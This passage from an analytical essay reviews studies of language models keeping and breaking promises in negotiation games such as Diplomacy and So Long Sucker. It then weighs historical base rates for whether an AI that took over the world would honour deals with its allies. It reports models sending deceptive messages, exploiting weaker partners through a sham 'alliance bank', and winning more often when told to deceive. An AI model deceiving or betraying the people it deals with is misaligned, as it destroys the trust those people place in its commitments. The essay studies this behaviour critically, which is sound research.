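The numbers don't measure the same thing, and some exaggerate the harm. The instructions in the one-round study told each model to maximise its own payout, which is nearly an instruction to break any promise that would reduce it. Some broken promises also helped everyone. In a game where five diners split a bill, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke its word 98.4% of the time, announcing that it would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken promise, but 6% to 14% of the models' orders in their game were invalid, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. They also relied on another AI model to identify the promises, and studied only eight games per model.

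The comparison with people is more informative because the AIs and humans played the same conquest game. The gap between the AI players as a group and the humans could easily have been chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 77.7% of its agreements, clearly more than the humans did, but it also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations. The 40 human participants came from one university and were playing a board game, so they may have taken betrayal lightly.

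In Diplomacy, the models broke their promises most often when keeping them took effort. They broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack. Rewarding an ally after a victory is more like joining an attack, since the victor has to give something up. As most of the models gained territory, they also came to rate the other powers as enemies. This would worry a prospective ally, although the leading player in Diplomacy has reason to be suspicious, because the others usually try to stop whoever is ahead. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even with a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that reluctance to attack friends slowed it down. o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when players could not negotiate, but by only 0.65 when they could, and the smaller gap could be chance.

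Models may also treat strong and weak partners differently. In the board game So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. *So Long Sucker*, a report on 162 games from January 2026, found that Gemini 3 Flash dominated the longer games, with 90% of wins. A write-up of 698 games lowered that figure to 70%. Gemini offered to keep other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank". The write-up describes the bank as a cover for betrayal and reports that Gemini cooperated with equals and exploited the weak. Because the rules require betrayal, the game cannot show how often a model would betray someone by choice, but it may show whom the model would choose to betray.

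Repeated dealings often made models more honest, as the reputation argument predicts. In the ten-round study, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the dining game but only 6% in the next, after seeing the results. GPT-5.2 broke 90% to 100% throughout that game. It also became less honest over the rounds of another game, in which one player had to volunteer to take a loss for the group. O'Neill and colleagues found that agents they told to deal with a single opponent kept 77.0% of their agreements, compared with 70.6% for agents free to choose their partners.

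Language models sometimes cooperate even when self-interest favors betrayal. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, and varied the chance that the match would end after any round. A selfish player should betray more often when the match is likely to end soon, but an OpenAI model cooperated every time when the chance of ending was 75%. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports that the models differed widely in how readily they forgave a betrayal. Training evidently can produce something that acts like a habit of cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, but they expect the habit to fail in a superintelligence.

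Instructions also had a large effect. When Sajja and colleagues told their agents not to breach, or gave them institutional reasons to comply, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the agents earned considerably less. When O'Neill and colleagues told their agents to deceive when necessary, the agents kept fewer agreements and won 32.7% of their games instead of 22.2%. Developers can therefore make a model more reliable, but those who don't may have a competitive advantage.

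None of these experiments measures how a winner treats its helpers, because in a conquest game play stops when somebody wins. A history of the Norman Conquest that ended at William's coronation would likewise leave out what became of Waltheof. A closer test would adapt an experiment by Ke and colleagues, in which two people allied to beat a third player and then had to divide the prize. Researchers could make one ally a language model, give it much more power after the victory, and see how much of the prize it gave the other. Even then, the model would know, or might guess, that it was playing a game.

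### A case outside the range of the old ones

A base rate is a good starting estimate when the new case could have come from the same group as the old ones. An insurer can use last year's house fires to predict next year's because the houses are similar. Those fires would be a poor guide to the fire risk of a building made of an untested material, however carefully the insurer had counted them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that victors as strong as their allies kept 60% of their promises, victors ten times as strong kept 50%, and victors a hundred times as strong kept 40%. If the rate keeps dropping by 10 points for each tenfold increase in strength, victors a million times as strong will keep none of their promises. But the rate might stop falling at a hundred to one, for instance because 40% of victors keep their word whatever their strength. In that case, victors a million times as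 strong would also keep 40%. Both patterns fit the three figures exactly, so more cases with victors at most a hundred times as strong would not show which is right.

The table of 28 allies has the same limitation, in addition to the uneven survival of its records. Every victor in it was a human or a government run by humans. Each needed food, soldiers and the cooperation of some of the people it ruled, had rivals it could not completely defeat, and expected its rulers to die. A superintelligence that had taken over the world might differ in all of these respects. Having no further need of people would make betrayal more likely, and so would a lack of honour, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about that. But a very long life and enormous wealth could make betrayal less likely, provided the AI had some reason to keep its word.

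Three of 21 historical victors rewarded their allies for fifty years, but that does not therefore mean an AI has a 14% chance of doing so. Even treating 14% as an upper limit would assume that the differences between an AI and past victors hurt its allies more than they help them, which the historical cases cannot show. Fifty years may also be the wrong period to consider, because an AI changes much faster than a kingdom.

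The reasoning behind the commitment problem carries over to AI better than the percentages do, because it applies to a machine as well as to a king or a company. But it cannot settle whether a particular AI would be better off breaking its word, which depends on what the AI wants. Researchers can study what AI systems want while they can still shut them down, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can yet look inside such a system and predict what it would want as a superintelligence.
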